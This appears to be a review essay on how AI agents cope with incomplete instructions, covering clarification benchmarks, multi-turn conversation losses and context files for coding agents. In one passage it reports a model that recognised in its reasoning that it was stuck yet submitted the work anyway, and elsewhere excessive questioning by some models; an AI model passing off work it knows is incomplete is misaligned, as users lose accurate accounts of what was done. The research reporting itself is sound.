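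1. A language model divides a full description into pieces of information and gives each piece two scores of 0, 0.5 or 1. Criticality is how badly a wrong value would damage the result, and guessability is how easily the agent could work the value out. A piece's priority is criticality × (1 − guessability). The name the user wants for an output file scores 1 × (1 − 0) = 1, while the name of an input file that the agent could find by listing a folder scores 1 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.5.
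2. The model deletes one or two pieces and tidies the sentence around the gap.
3. Agents attempt the new version several times. A version is "outcome-critical" if they never succeed, "divergent" if their results vary and include a success, and "benign" if they succeed in the same way every time. The researchers discard versions that have become a different but valid task, as when "find all users aged 18 to 34" turns into "find all users".

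The third step is necessary because deleting words doesn't always delete information. In one office task, the agent has to make a spreadsheet of each employee's total earnings, calculated from attendance data and salary rates. The incomplete version omits the instruction to calculate earnings but keeps the column heading "Total Earnings", so a payroll clerk could easily work out what to do.

However, a version counts as "outcome-critical" if the agents used for sorting failed without the missing information, and other agents might still solve it. Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 45% of the 31 outcome-critical software tasks without asking any questions, while GPT-5.2 solved none. For many of these tasks, then, switching models was enough to make up for the missing information.

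The clearest results come from MCP-Atlas, the tool-use benchmark, where a task counts as solved if at least one of three attempts succeeds. Claude Opus 4.5 solved 100% of the tasks with full descriptions, 60.5% with one piece of information deleted and 38.7% with two. Letting it ask the user raised its score by 13.2 points with one piece deleted and by 41.9 points, to 80.6%, with two.

The 100% figure comes from how Pu and colleagues chose the tasks, keeping only those that Opus 4.5 and two other models had already solved at least once. Some of the later failures may therefore be due to chance, on tasks that Opus solves only occasionally, but chance is unlikely to explain a 61-point fall. The agents were also better prepared than most, because their instructions warned that the task might be missing critical information and told them to use the question tool for any missing details. The recovery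 therefore shows how much answers help an agent that already suspects information is missing.

Even with that warning, the models differed widely in how often they asked questions. GPT-5.2 asked the user questions in 97% of its MCP-Atlas runs, and another language model, acting as judge, found excessive questioning in 38% of all its runs that included a question, the highest share of any model. Sonnet 4.5 gained the same 32 points on MCP-Atlas with fewer than half as many questions. The Gemini models asked too few questions. Gemini 3 Flash asked in half of its MCP-Atlas runs and in none of its software runs.

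Frequent questions sometimes helped. On the software tasks, GPT-5.2's success rate rose from 69% without questions to 91% with them, while Sonnet 4.5 asked in only 11% of runs and stayed at 79%. But GPT-5.2's gain is probably overstated. Without questions, it had solved none of the outcome-critical versions and all of the others, which suggests that the researchers used its failures to choose the outcome-critical group. It would have solved some of those on a second try even without an answer to its questions.

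### Whether people would have done better

Neither experiment included people, and no study appears to have given people and agents the same incomplete versions of tasks like these. The nearest comparison is *Referential ambiguity and clarification requests* (2025), which examines dialogues in which one person tells another what to build. It reports that people rarely asked about ambiguous wording, while language models given the same dialogues sometimes did. One human builder, told to do "the same thing on the other side", carried on without asking and then found that a lot of work had to be mirrored. People can evidently also be too slow to ask, at least when building takes little effort and their partner is still there to correct them.

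Without human results, nobody can tell how many of the failures a skilled person would have avoided. In AM-Bench, success falls from 76.5% to an average of about 20% across the incomplete descriptions. People would probably avoid some of these losses but not all, since some gaps in the two experiments are impossible to fill, like the unstated line count, and others are easy, like the payroll heading. The experiments strongly support the claim that agents' results depend on their instructions, but they don't show how many failures are due to the instructions and how many to the agent.

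Experiments without human results can still be informative if the agent can always get the missing information by asking. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) tests this with 300 programming and database tasks. Each contains three to five gaps or contradictions that the agent can't resolve by searching or guessing, and a tool answers any question aimed at one of them. Claude Opus 4.6 solved 90.7% of the database tasks within three attempts when it had all the information in advance. When it had to ask, it solved 39.3%, the best result of the four models tested. GPT-5.3-Codex fell from 86.0% to 5.3%.

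It is fair to hold the agent responsible for failing these tasks, since it had a way to get the missing information and didn't use it well. But the scores somewhat exaggerate the weakness. One unresolved gap is enough to fail a task, so an agent can resolve most of the gaps and still fail most of the tasks. Opus 4.6 resolved 61% of the gaps in the database tasks. If a task has four gaps and the agent resolves each independently with that probability, it has a 14% chance of resolving all four in one attempt and a 36% chance of doing so at least once in three attempts, which is close to the actual score.

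### When a question is worth its cost

Asking about everything isn't the answer, because each question interrupts someone. The usual approach is to value a question by how much its answer would improve the result. In a simple version, asking is worthwhile if:

chance that the guess is wrong × chance that the user can answer × cost of a wrong result > cost of the interruption

Suppose an agent is 70% sure that a board wants a pitch for investment rather than a cost-cutting plan. Making the wrong deck would waste 120 minutes, and answering a question would take the user 12. If the user is certain to know the answer, asking saves an average of 0.3 × 120 = 36 minutes, so asking is clearly worthwhile. If the agent is 95% sure, asking saves an average of only 6 minutes, less than the question takes, so the agent should go ahead without asking. It should also go ahead if it is 70% sure but there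 is only a one-in-four chance that the user knows, because asking then saves an average of 9 minutes.

The formula undervalues some questions. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026) notes that a question with little immediate value can still be useful if its answer leads to a better question. For example, learning who will attend the meeting may not change the slides, but it may reveal that a new investor is coming, in which case the agent should ask what the investor already knows.

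Pu and colleagues tested how agents respond to the burden of interrupting a user by changing one note in Sonnet 4.5's instructions. When the note said that the user was very busy and that the agent should interrupt only to avoid a factual failure, the agent asked 124 questions in 300 runs, and the average share of each task it completed was 16.7 points higher than with no user to ask. With no note, it asked 186 questions and gained 23.3 points. When the note said that the user was sitting with it, waiting to answer, it asked 266 and gained 25.6. Going from 124 to 186 questions therefore added 6.6 points, while the next 80 questions added only 2.3. An agent should probably ask those last 80 only if the user has time to spare.

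Timing matters too, because an agent that asks late may already have done the wrong work. In *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026) supplied the missing information for 84 of the LHAW versions at set points in the run, whether or not the agent had asked. On the tool-use tasks, agents that learned the goal 10% of the way through solved 78%, almost as many as with a full description. Those that learned it 30% of the way through solved 50%, and learning it at 70% or later did not help.

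Gulati and colleagues conclude that answers about goals lose nearly all their value after the first tenth of a run, while answers about which data to use stay valuable until about halfway. Their figures support this only in part. On the software tasks, agents that learned the goal 90% of the way through still solved 71%, compared with 46% for those that never learned it. On the tool-use tasks, telling agents halfway through which data to use raised success only from 33% to 36%. These results come from small groups of 18 to 28 task-model pairs. Early answers seem to be usually better, but the results don't establish a fixed deadline for each kind of question.

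When the models could decide for themselves whether and when to ask questions on office tasks, they tended to ask late. GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of sessions, with its first question coming on average 43% of the way through. Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23%, about halfway through, and Gemini 3 Flash never asked. On tasks from the same office benchmark in LHAW, the rates were much higher, at 87% for GPT-5.2, 79% for Sonnet 4.5 and 32% for Gemini 3 Flash. The explicit warning about missing information may explain part of the difference.

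### Habit or ability

Trinh and colleagues argue that the bottleneck is judgement, not capability. Their claim is true by definition if capability means what a model can do once it has the information a task needs, but it doesn't explain why agents fail to ask for missing information. They may not notice that it is missing, or they may notice and carry on without it.

There is good evidence that some agents notice that information is missing and carry on anyway. In *Knowing but Not Showing*, Su and Cardie (2026) gave ten models trivia questions with several possible answers, such as who played Annie, a role that different actresses have played in different films. When asked whether such a question was ambiguous, most of the models said yes 60% to 80% of the time. These rates overstate how well the models recognise ambiguity, because many of them also called clear questions ambiguous. When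 just asked to answer, the models almost always did, and even the Claude models, which asked for clarification most often, did so in only about 5% of cases. The models were old, such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but Opus 4.6 behaved similarly in HiL-Bench. In 45% of one class of its failures, it acknowledged in its reasoning that it was stuck and submitted the work anyway.

*Coding Agents Are Guessing* found that the harness also affects how often a model asks. When descriptions were incomplete, DeepSeek V4 Pro asked in 47.3% of AM-Bench runs in the NullClaw harness and 3.0% in OpenClaw. Both harnesses used the same model, so its ability to recognise a gap can't explain a difference that large. This result, like Sonnet's response to a note about a busy user, suggests that how often an agent asks is largely a habit.

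Asking about the right things takes more than a habit of asking questions. When Opus 4.6 could read the description of a database task but not explore the database, the share of gaps it found fell from 61% to 11%. It could find most gaps only after looking at the data and understanding what the request required. With full access, Gemini 3.1 Pro found almost as many gaps as Opus, but only 36% of its questions were relevant, compared with 54% for Opus. Instructing it to ask more often wouldn't make its questions more relevant, and could make them less so.

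Trinh and colleagues trained a model with 32 billion weights on 120 tasks. They rewarded it for each question about a detail that was actually missing, penalised irrelevant or repeated questions, and added a reward for the share of missing details it found. After training, the model asked better questions and solved more tasks. A version trained only on database tasks also improved at software tasks, and one trained only on software tasks improved at database tasks, so the model hadn't just memorised which details database users tend to leave out.

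Other researchers report similar gains. The agent in *CLEAT* (2026) asked for clarification on 85.6% of vague instructions. It correctly decided whether to ask on 84% of all instructions, vague and complete, which it couldn't have done by asking every time. *Asking What Matters* (2026) describes a model trained to ask relevant questions that users can answer. The model matched GPT-5's results on software tasks with missing information, and asked 3.0 questions on average, compared with GPT-5's 5.1.

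Asking for missing information can still count as an ability even though models learn it through training, just as solving olympiad problems does. A user or harness builder can make an agent ask more often by adding a sentence to its instructions, but so far, teaching it which missing information matters has been left to the people who train the model.

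## Instructions given piece by piece in conversation

In the experiments with shortened descriptions, the agent didn't get the missing part of the task unless it asked. In ordinary conversation, users often start with a vague request and add details over several messages. Even when users eventually supply everything, models do much worse than when they get the same information in one message. Researchers disagree about whether this is a failure of the model's ability or of communication between the model and its user.

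### Cutting up an instruction

Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, took 600 instructions from existing tests and split each one into pieces. In one mathematics problem, Jay can build 20 snowballs an hour but 2 melt every 15 minutes, and the task is to work out when he will have 60. The first piece contains only the question of how long it will be before Jay is ready for the snowball fight. The other four mention his sister, his hourly rate, the target and the melting.

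Another language model, GPT-4o-mini, plays the user, opening with the general request and then revealing at most one piece per message, whichever best fits the conversation. The model being tested isn't told that more details are coming, and it can answer, ask a question or discuss the problem. The conversation ends when the tested model answers correctly or the user has no pieces left, so the tested model may get several attempts.

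For comparison, the models also received the full instruction in one message, either in its original wording or as a bulleted list of the pieces. The list is a control for any information lost in the splitting and rewording. The table gives the scores of GPT-4.1, one of the strongest of the 15 models.

| Task | Original instruction | All pieces in one list | One piece at a time |
|---|---|---|---|
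| Python code | 96.6 | 88.7 | 72.6 |
| Database queries | 93.0 | 86.5 | 46.0 |
| Calls to software tools | 94.7 | 98.5 | 62.9 |
| Captions for tables | 54.6 | 54.4 | 28.6 |
| School mathematics | 91.7 | 89.7 | 70.7 |
| Summaries with citations | 26.5 | 26.8 | 13.3 |

Across all the models, scores with the list averaged 95.1% of those with the original instruction. When the pieces came one at a time, scores fell by an average of 39%. The 39% is an average of the percentage losses on each task, so halving a low summary score counts as much as halving a high database score. Since the list lowered scores so little, most of the loss must come from spreading the information over a conversation.

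The length of a conversation doesn't by itself explain the drop in performance. GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini did worse even when the instruction was split into only two pieces, but not on a translation task in which each message added two more sentences to translate. A new sentence hardly changes the translation of the earlier ones, whereas in a problem about counting snowballs, learning that they melt changes the whole answer.

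### Ability and reliability

Laban and colleagues ran each instruction ten times in each format, which let them separate the loss into lower aptitude and higher unreliability. They define aptitude as a model's 90th-percentile score on an instruction, roughly its best result, and unreliability as the gap between its 90th- and 10th-percentile scores. Giving the instruction in pieces lowered aptitude by 16% and raised unreliability by 112%. The best and worst runs of the same instruction differed by about 50 points on average.

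This seems to show that the models kept most of their ability but became erratic, though the definitions favor that conclusion. On a task marked right or wrong, two successes in ten runs are enough for full aptitude under the usual way of calculating percentiles. A model that fell from ten successes to three would show no loss of aptitude. The result does establish that models can still do many tasks at least some of the time when the details arrive gradually. But someone who has one conversation with a model that succeeds three times in ten would reasonably call it less able.

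Models choose their words partly at random, but this does not fully explain the problem. When that randomness was set as low as possible for both the model and the simulated user, GPT-4o's unreliability was still about 30 points with instructions given piece by piece, compared with 3 when it got the whole instruction at once. One different word early in a conversation can change everything that follows.

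### A guess that nobody corrects

The snowball problem shows how a model can handle each new message sensibly and still end up wrong. In an invented conversation, the model responds to the first message by guessing that Jay needs 15 minutes to put on warm clothes and 45 minutes to make snowballs. When the user says that Jay makes 20 an hour and wants 60, the model changes the 45 minutes to three hours. When the user adds that some melt, the model calculates that he gains only 20 − 8 = 12 an hour and so needs five hours. It then answers five hours and 15 minutes. The correct answer is five hours. The user never mentioned warm clothes, so nothing prompted the model to remove the 15 minutes it had added for them.

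A real conversation with Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, went wrong in a similar way. The task was to calculate a total number of calories from six pieces of information. The model began by describing four pastries that had nothing to do with the problem. It interpreted the user's later details correctly but kept updating the pastries it had invented alongside them. Eventually, instead of the total the user had asked for, it gave a figure for mini blueberry muffins alone, which was only half of the calculation. The correct total was 85,000 calories.

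In the programming and mathematics conversations, models that first attempted an answer in the first fifth scored 30.9 on average, while those that waited until the last fifth scored 64.4. This doesn't prove that answering early causes the failures, since some problems may both lead models to answer early and be harder to solve. But the answers also got longer with each attempt, as would happen if models kept parts of their earlier guesses. Even the correct programs were 27% longer than those written from a single message.

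### Whether any information is missing

Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, argue that the models' capability isn't at fault. In their view, an early guess is a reasonable move for a model whose developers trained it to be helpful, because most users would rather have a provisional answer than a string of questions. The trouble is that the model guesses what a typical user would want, and this user wants something else. They express the idea in a formula:

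P(R | C) = Σ P(R | I) × P(I | C), summed over every possible intent I

- C is the conversation so far, R is a response and I is something the user might want.
- P(I | C) is the inference part, the probability that the model settles on that intent after reading the conversation.
- P(R | I) is the execution part, the probability that it gives that response once it has settled on the intent.

The reasoning model DeepSeek V3.2 Thinking scored 94.7 with full instructions and 60.8 when it received them piece by piece. If it solves problems equally well in both cases, and always gives a wrong answer when it misreads the user's intent, then it inferred the right intent in 64% of the piece-by-piece conversations (60.8 ÷ 94.7) and solved the wrong problem in the rest.

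Liu and colleagues also claim that neither larger models nor better training can close the gap alone, because users leave things out and a model can't recover information that the conversation doesn't contain. The same reasoning applied to the two companies with identical files and different boards, and it is correct whenever the information is absent. It applies to the first message about Jay, which no model could answer, but not to the last, because by then the user has revealed every piece, and the bulleted list shows that the pieces are enough. Liu and colleagues write later in the paper that the model "usually has access to the raw information".

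Their remedy supports the same conclusion. They add a mediator, a language model that reads the conversation and rewrites it as one complete request for the assistant to answer. The mediator follows general rules, which another model derived by comparing failed conversations with the corresponding full instructions. One rule is to collect the numbers and details the user gave and ignore the assistant's speculation. The rules don't specify what a particular user wants, so the mediator has to find that in the conversation.

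| Model | Full instruction | One piece at a time | With mediator |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 86.9 | 53.6 | 73.9 |
| GPT-5.2 | 91.1 | 48.5 | 72.6 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 Thinking | 94.7 | 60.8 | 81.9 |

These are averages over four tasks. Liu and colleagues report 92.7 for GPT-5.2 with full instructions, but their four scores average 91.1. The mediator recovers 57% to 62% of the loss. A memory tool that looks up facts from earlier in the conversation raised GPT-4o-mini's score only to 56.5, so forgetting seems to explain little of the problem.

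Laban and colleagues have evidence that the rest of the conversation affects the answer even once the intent is clear, though the formula also assumes it doesn't. When they added a final message repeating everything the user had said, GPT-4o's average score over four tasks rose from 59.1 to 76.6. It scored 90.9 when it got the same details as a list with no conversation before it. The model had all the details in one message both times, so the earlier conversation must account for most of the 14-point difference.

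The model interprets the intent correctly when it gets the same details alone. If its old guesses still lead it to misread the intent after the reminder, as a defender of the formula could say, then the failure is in how it uses its information.

Liu and colleagues' argument is stronger outside the experiment, because real users often never supply all the details. Laban and colleagues cite a study in which people who had to convey a complete instruction through a chat interface included everything only 34% of the time. A model can't learn from training what a particular user left out, though it can learn to ask.

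### Training a model on its own better answers

Chen, Wu and Leskovec (2026) have since tested the claim about training fairly directly. In *Found in Conversation*, they trained five small models, with 3 to 14 billion weights, in two stages to do as well in conversation as they already did with a single message.

1. The model studies example conversations in which the assistant holds off or asks for a missing detail, and answers only when it has everything.
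2. Two copies of the model work on the same problem. One gets all the pieces in a list, and the other gets them over a conversation that includes its own earlier replies. Training adjusts the second copy so that, at each word of the final answer, its predictions move closer to those of the first.

The second stage only carries over to conversation what the model can already do with the list, without giving it new facts or a stronger model to imitate. On school mathematics, Llama 3.1 8B improved from 44.7 to 71.7 in conversation, matching the 71.5 it had originally scored with the list. Phi-4, a 14-billion-weight model from Microsoft, improved from 61.2 to 82.4, compared with 89.4 with the list. All five models reached 92% to 100% of their original list scores.

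So training alone can close most of the gap, at least for small models and users who eventually say everything. However, it lowered the smallest model's score with the list from 60.2 to 52.6. The improvement also carried over to database conversations, where Phi-4's score rose from 38.5 to 82.2 after a short extra round of training on the format of database answers. It had scored 85.0 with the list.

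Learning to wait, the first stage of training, raised Llama 3.1 8B's score from 44.7 to 55.6, about 40% of the total gain. The rest came from learning to answer well at the end of a conversation. Simply instructing the models to wait until they had every value did not reliably help. It raised Phi-4's score from 61.2 to 67.9 but lowered Llama's from 44.7 to 31.3.

The simulated users never changed their goals, which makes the test easier than real work. Chen, Wu and Leskovec did test a version in which the user gave false values and later corrected them. The trained Llama model got 69.5% right, compared with 71.0% on the same problems without the false values, but this version covered only 20 problems. In *Mitigating Lost in Multi-turn Conversation via Curriculum RL*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) train models differently, rewarding them for accurate answers and for abstaining.

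Chen, Wu and Leskovec call the gap "behavioral rather than capability-bound", since the models could already solve the problems. Liu and colleagues also deny that a lack of capability is the cause, though the two groups disagree about how to fix it. But keeping track of what someone has said over five messages, like asking the right questions, can count as an ability even if models have to learn it through training.

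Users can also avoid many of these failures by opening a new conversation and putting all their instructions in one message, as Laban and colleagues recommend. The failures are therefore like the 30 contested office tasks in the earlier example, which would have succeeded with either a better brief or a better solver.

### Models misled by their own replies

If the model's earlier guesses cause the damage, deleting them should help. Li, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this in *What if LLMs Ate Their Words*. They took 2,973 finished conversations, replaced every model reply except the last with "Acknowledged", left the user's messages unchanged, and had the model write its final answer again.

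The average score rose only from 55.0 to 57.7, but results varied widely between tasks. Scores on tool calls rose by 22.3 points, while scores on programming fell by 13.3. A draft program can contain useful work as well as mistakes. On the tasks marked right or wrong, the change turned 303 of 595 failures into successes and 195 of 1,329 successes into failures. The benefit doesn't seem to come from shortening the conversation, because repeating "Acknowledged" to match the length of the original replies had almost the same effect.

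The five models in this study lost between 13.7 and 22.4 points when instructions came in pieces, and removing their replies recovered only a small part of the loss. The models' own guesses therefore can't be the whole explanation. Models apparently also have trouble combining details from several messages, even with nothing misleading in between. However, a long run of "Acknowledged" is an unusual conversation and may cause problems of its own, since DeepSeek V3.2 did 14.9 points worse with it.

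Li and colleagues also changed one reply at a time in 237 conversations that had gone badly. In 63.7% of them, at least one change improved the result. Some of this is probably luck, because each conversation was retried about six times. If every retry had a 15% chance of doing better regardless of the change, at least one of six would do better 62% of the time. The study is better evidence that replies differ in their effects. On average, 31.5% of the changes helped, 10.8% hurt and the rest made no difference.

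A harness would therefore do better to find the harmful replies than to delete every reply. *Where Did We Go Wrong?* (Morosini, Sun and Perakis, 2026) describes a way to do this when the assistant has misinterpreted the user. In its example, a traveller says "Not before 6 p.m.", and the assistant records that the flight must leave before 6 p.m. Every flight it proposes after that will be wrong. When the traveller rejects one, the assistant learns that it has made a mistake but not where.

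Their method, Loci, estimates how likely each possible flight is to be the one the traveller wants, given everything recorded so far and the rejection. For each recorded interpretation, it then adds up the probabilities of the flights that the interpretation rules out. If "before 6 p.m." rules out flights with a combined probability of 80%, there is an 80% chance that this interpretation is wrong. Loci deletes interpretations that are very likely to be wrong, checks doubtful ones with the user and keeps the rest. In free-form conversations on four subjects, it needed 46% to 79% fewer extra turns to recover from a failure than the best alternative. But it needs a list of possible answers to compare, and there is one for flights but not for board presentations.

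### Newer models

Progress on this problem has been slower than on mathematics or unfamiliar games. According to The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy*, Laban's team repeated the test in early 2026 on models from GPT-5 onwards and found that the loss had shrunk from 39% to 33%. Some models lost only 10% to 20% on Python tasks. In the September study by Li, Li and colleagues, GPT-5.6 Luna lost 13.7 points and Grok 4.5 lost 16.4, compared with 19.3 for the much older GPT-4o. Neither test included GPT-6.2 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2, so the loss may be smaller for the best models of December 2026.

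A model that does better with complete instructions won't necessarily do better in conversation. Grok 4.5 had the highest score of the five models with full instructions, but Luna's score fell less when the instructions came in pieces. *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026) found a starker case in questions that require combining several facts. Llama 3.3 70B beat Google's Gemma by 5.1 points when each question came in one message, but the two were level when it came in pieces. A company that chose between them on the usual tests would pick Llama for an advantage that disappears when its staff give instructions piece by piece.

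Real users also change their minds. This may be harder for a model to handle than new details, because it has to discard something the user said. *You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't* (October 2026) compares single messages with matched conversations in which users clarify, reject or revise a request. Frontier models still did worse in the conversations, and the gap could persist or grow in longer ones.

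## Context files and context engineering for coding agents

Some people who work with coding agents keep a file called AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md in the project's main folder so that they don't have to explain the same things in every message. The file describes the project, the commands for building and testing it, and the team's conventions. Many harnesses load it automatically, and *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) reports that over 60,000 public code repositories include one. If missing context holds agents back, these files should make them succeed more often. Two experiments tested this and neither found a clear improvement, but other kinds of context do make a large difference.

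### Six techniques and what they are for

An instruction file is one of several ways to manage what goes into a model's context. For *Harness Engineering* (2026), Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues read the source code of eleven harnesses, including Claude Code and Codex CLI. Their findings largely match Anthropic's 2025 guidance, which advises developers to look for the smallest set of text that gives the model what it needs.

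Standing instruction files hold what an agent should know at the start of every task. Codex joins all the AGENTS.md files from the project's main folder down to the folder it is working in, with the most specific one last. Mistral Vibe loads the top-level file at the start but adds a subfolder's file only when the agent reads something in that subfolder, which keeps irrelevant rules out of the context window.

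Retrieval on demand leaves information outside the context window until the agent looks for it. The harnesses give the agent simple tools for this, such as searching the code for a word or listing files. None of the harnesses searches code by similarity of meaning. Some also retrieve tool descriptions on demand. Claude Code has 43 tools but describes only a core group to the model at first. The model can search for the rest.

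Codex replaces a long history with a summary, which Anthropic calls compaction. Seven of the eleven harnesses do this automatically. Claude Code starts when about 13,000 tokens of space remain, and afterwards reloads up to five files. Gemini CLI starts when the history passes half of the model's limit, and keeps the latest 30% word for word. A summary can lose a detail that matters later, so the Hermes harness stores the original conversation where the agent can still search it. A milder option is to delete only the raw output of old tool calls.

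Notes kept outside the context window preserve an agent's progress when the harness cuts its history. *Anthropic Context Engineering*, a summary of the company's guidance, describes a Claude agent that kept tallies this way over thousands of steps of a Pokémon game. Notes can also carry over from one session to the next. In Codex, a separate agent writes and tidies these notes by itself, while Gemini CLI puts proposed notes in an inbox for the user to approve. Reviewing the notes takes the user time, but a wrong note could mislead the agent in every later session.

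A skill is a folder of reusable instructions for one kind of job, sometimes with scripts and templates. In OpenCode, for example, the model sees only a skill's name and short description until it opens that skill. Nine of the eleven harnesses support skills.

Finally, an agent can hand part of a job to a sub-agent that has a fresh context window. According to Anthropic, a sub-agent may use tens of thousands of tokens but often returns a summary of only 1,000 to 2,000. The main agent gets the findings without filling its own window with the search. But it has to brief the sub-agent, and its brief can leave things out, just as a person's can.

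### Why more text can make results worse

Most of these techniques keep text out of the context window, because models gradually become less accurate at using their input as it gets longer. Anthropic attributes this partly to training, which gives models less practice at connecting facts that are far apart.

Long inputs also fill the context window. Lewis (2026), in *Same Model, Different Harness*, ran Qwen3.6 on 169 software repairs with a window of 20,480 tokens. The model solved 43 with a harness that kept the output of every command in full and stopped when the window was full. It solved 72 with a version that shortened old output and also stepped in when the model kept repeating a failing command. With a window of 262,144 tokens, the two versions did about equally well.

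This is good evidence that running out of space hurts performance, but it doesn't show that extra text distracts a model, because the first version ended the run when it had no room left. The result with the large window doesn't rule out distraction either, because the second version didn't start shortening the input until it filled half the window, or about 131,000 tokens. Many runs may never have reached that length.

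*SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence that extra guidance can hurt. It tested agents on 87 specialist tasks with and without expert-selected skills. Compact skills raised the success rate by 19.0 points and standard-length ones by 21.5, but comprehensive documentation raised it by only 0.7. The success rate rose by 19.0 points on tasks that came with two or three skills, and by 10.1 on tasks with four or more. These comparisons are between different tasks, so the tasks with longer guidance may have been harder to help with.

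The records of individual runs show more directly how guidance can hurt. On 13 of the 87 tasks, agents did worse with the skills than without them. In some cases the skill prescribed an unnecessarily heavy procedure, and in others it replaced a better approach that the model would have used on its own. The problem in these cases was the advice itself, so a shorter version might have done as much damage.

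### Whether instruction files raise success rates

Gloaguen and colleagues collected 138 tasks from 12 little-known Python repositories whose developers had written instruction files. They ran four agents on each task with no file, with a file the agent had generated, and with the developers' file. The table shows the percentage of tasks solved, as measured by hidden tests.

| Agent | No file | Machine-written file | Developers' file |
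|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with Sonnet 4.5 | 73.2 | 65.2 | 70.3 |
| Codex with GPT-5.2 | 65.2 | 68.1 | 68.1 |
| Codex with GPT-5.1 mini | 54.3 | 50.7 | 55.8 |
| Qwen Code with Qwen3-30B | 45.7 | 47.1 | 53.6 |
| Average | 59.6 | 57.8 | 62.0 |

The machine-written files lowered the average by 1.8 points, which could easily be chance (p = 0.37). They also made almost no difference on SWE-bench Lite, a set of 300 tasks from well-known repositories. The developers' files added 2.4 points (p = 0.21), but a difference at least this large would turn up about one time in five if the files had no effect. Machine-written files raised the cost of a task by 20% on SWE-bench Lite and 23% on the new tasks, and the developers' files raised it by about 19%.

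The developers' files may still have an effect, even though the measured one wasn't statistically significant. A rough calculation from the p-value gives a plausible range from a loss of about one point to a gain of about six. A six-point gain would be worth having, but even that is small if missing context is supposed to be the main thing holding agents back.

Agents followed the files, so ignored instructions don't explain why the files failed. When a file mentioned uv, a tool for managing Python software, agents used it 1.6 times per task on average, compared with fewer than 0.01 times when no file mentioned it. Agents with instruction files also ran more tests and read more files, which raised costs without solving many more tasks. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* reports the same pattern in its wider review, where improving one part of a system often doesn't improve the final result.

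Much of the text was redundant, because an agent can list the folders and read the documentation for itself. Nearly all the files that three of the four models generated included an overview of the repository, yet agents with a file didn't find the relevant code any sooner. When Gloaguen and colleagues deleted all the other documentation and tested three of the agents again, the machine-written files raised success by an average of 2.7 points. So the files can help when they contain information the agent can't find elsewhere.

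Khatri (2026), in *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?*, reached a similar result with newer models. Khatri took 17 real changes from three Python repositories and compared three conditions across 288 scored runs: no instruction file, the whole file in every prompt, and a set of topic files that the agent could open as needed. Claude Code succeeded in 53.3% of runs without the file and 55.6% in each of the other conditions. Codex succeeded in 58.8% without the file, 56.9% with the whole file and 52.9% with the topic files.

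Khatri then examined runs in which an agent failed only a few hidden tests, and concluded that the agents had lacked implementation skill rather than knowledge of the repository. One agent, for example, built an entire optimisation step correctly except for one bug.

Another case is less clear. The software had to renew a login token before it expired, but the agent wrote code that retried after a request failed. Khatri counts this as a poor design choice, but if the team's request to the agent didn't say which behaviour they wanted, one more sentence might have fixed it. In a third case, Khatri says the gap was in "exact behavioral specification", which also sounds like something a fuller request could have supplied. The near-misses show that the instruction files didn't contain what the agents needed, but some agents may still have needed more information.

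### What the two experiments could have missed

Gloaguen and colleagues found many of the original requests too vague to test fairly, so they had a model rewrite all 138 into detailed descriptions, using any related discussion and the correct solution. This may have hidden some of the benefit of instruction files, which have less to add when a request is already detailed.

To measure the effect of rewriting, Gloaguen and colleagues also rewrote the SWE-bench task descriptions. Without any instruction file, GPT-5.2's success rate rose from 57.0% to 70.8%, and Qwen3-30B's rose from 30.3% to 46.9%. These gains of 14 to 17 points were several times as large as those from instruction files, which strongly supports the view that poor task descriptions hold agents back. Some of the gain may come from hints, because the model that wrote the descriptions had seen the correct solution. The researchers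 checked their 138 descriptions and found none that gave the answer away, but a description can narrow the agent's search without revealing the answer.

The rewriting doesn't explain why machine-written files failed to help. With the original SWE-bench descriptions, these files lowered GPT-5.2's score by about two points and raised Qwen's by about two. Nobody could test developers' files with SWE-bench's vague requests, because its repositories had no such files. Khatri used developers' files with the original descriptions, but those came from people proposing a finished change, who may have explained it more fully than someone requesting work that hasn't started.

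Khatri's study is also too small to settle the question. Khatri calculates that it had only a 57% chance of detecting even a 30-point effect, and that detecting a 10-point effect reliably would take 120 to 200 tasks. The study is mainly useful as a second result in the same direction.

The more important limitation is that hidden tests check whether a program works, but not whether it follows the team's conventions for naming, structure or choice of tools. Those conventions are a large part of what developers put in these files. Since agents do follow such instructions, the files probably make their code more acceptable to the team in ways that neither experiment measured. A team that has to rewrite working code to fit its conventions would reasonably count that code as a failure.

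Instruction files may also save time. In one of Khatri's repositories, the file included a warning that the full set of tests took more than 20 minutes. Claude Code ran the full set 3.67 times per task without the file and 2.44 times with it, and the average time fell from 2,689 to 2,066 seconds. This covers only five tasks, and Khatri noticed the pattern after the fact. But it is plausible that the warning made the difference, because without it an agent learns that the tests are slow only by running them.

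### Swapping one general-purpose harness for another

If context management matters as much as its advocates think, a harness that does a lot of it should beat one that does none. In *What Does a Harness Buy?*, Liu and Han (2026) compared Claude Code and OpenCode with mini-SWE-agent, which has a single tool and never shortens the history, so a run ends if the context window overflows. They tested seven models and reran the same model in the same harness to see how much results vary by chance.

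In a typical comparison on 45 hard software repairs, rerunning the same model in the same harness changed the outcome of 13% of tasks. Switching harnesses also changed 13%, while switching models changed 26%. On a larger set of 445 mostly easier repairs, scores in Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent differed by an average of only 0.2 points across four models. Claude Opus 5.5, the strongest model in the comparison, solved 36 or 37 of the 45 hard tasks in Claude Code, 37 in mini-SWE-agent and 38 in OpenCode.

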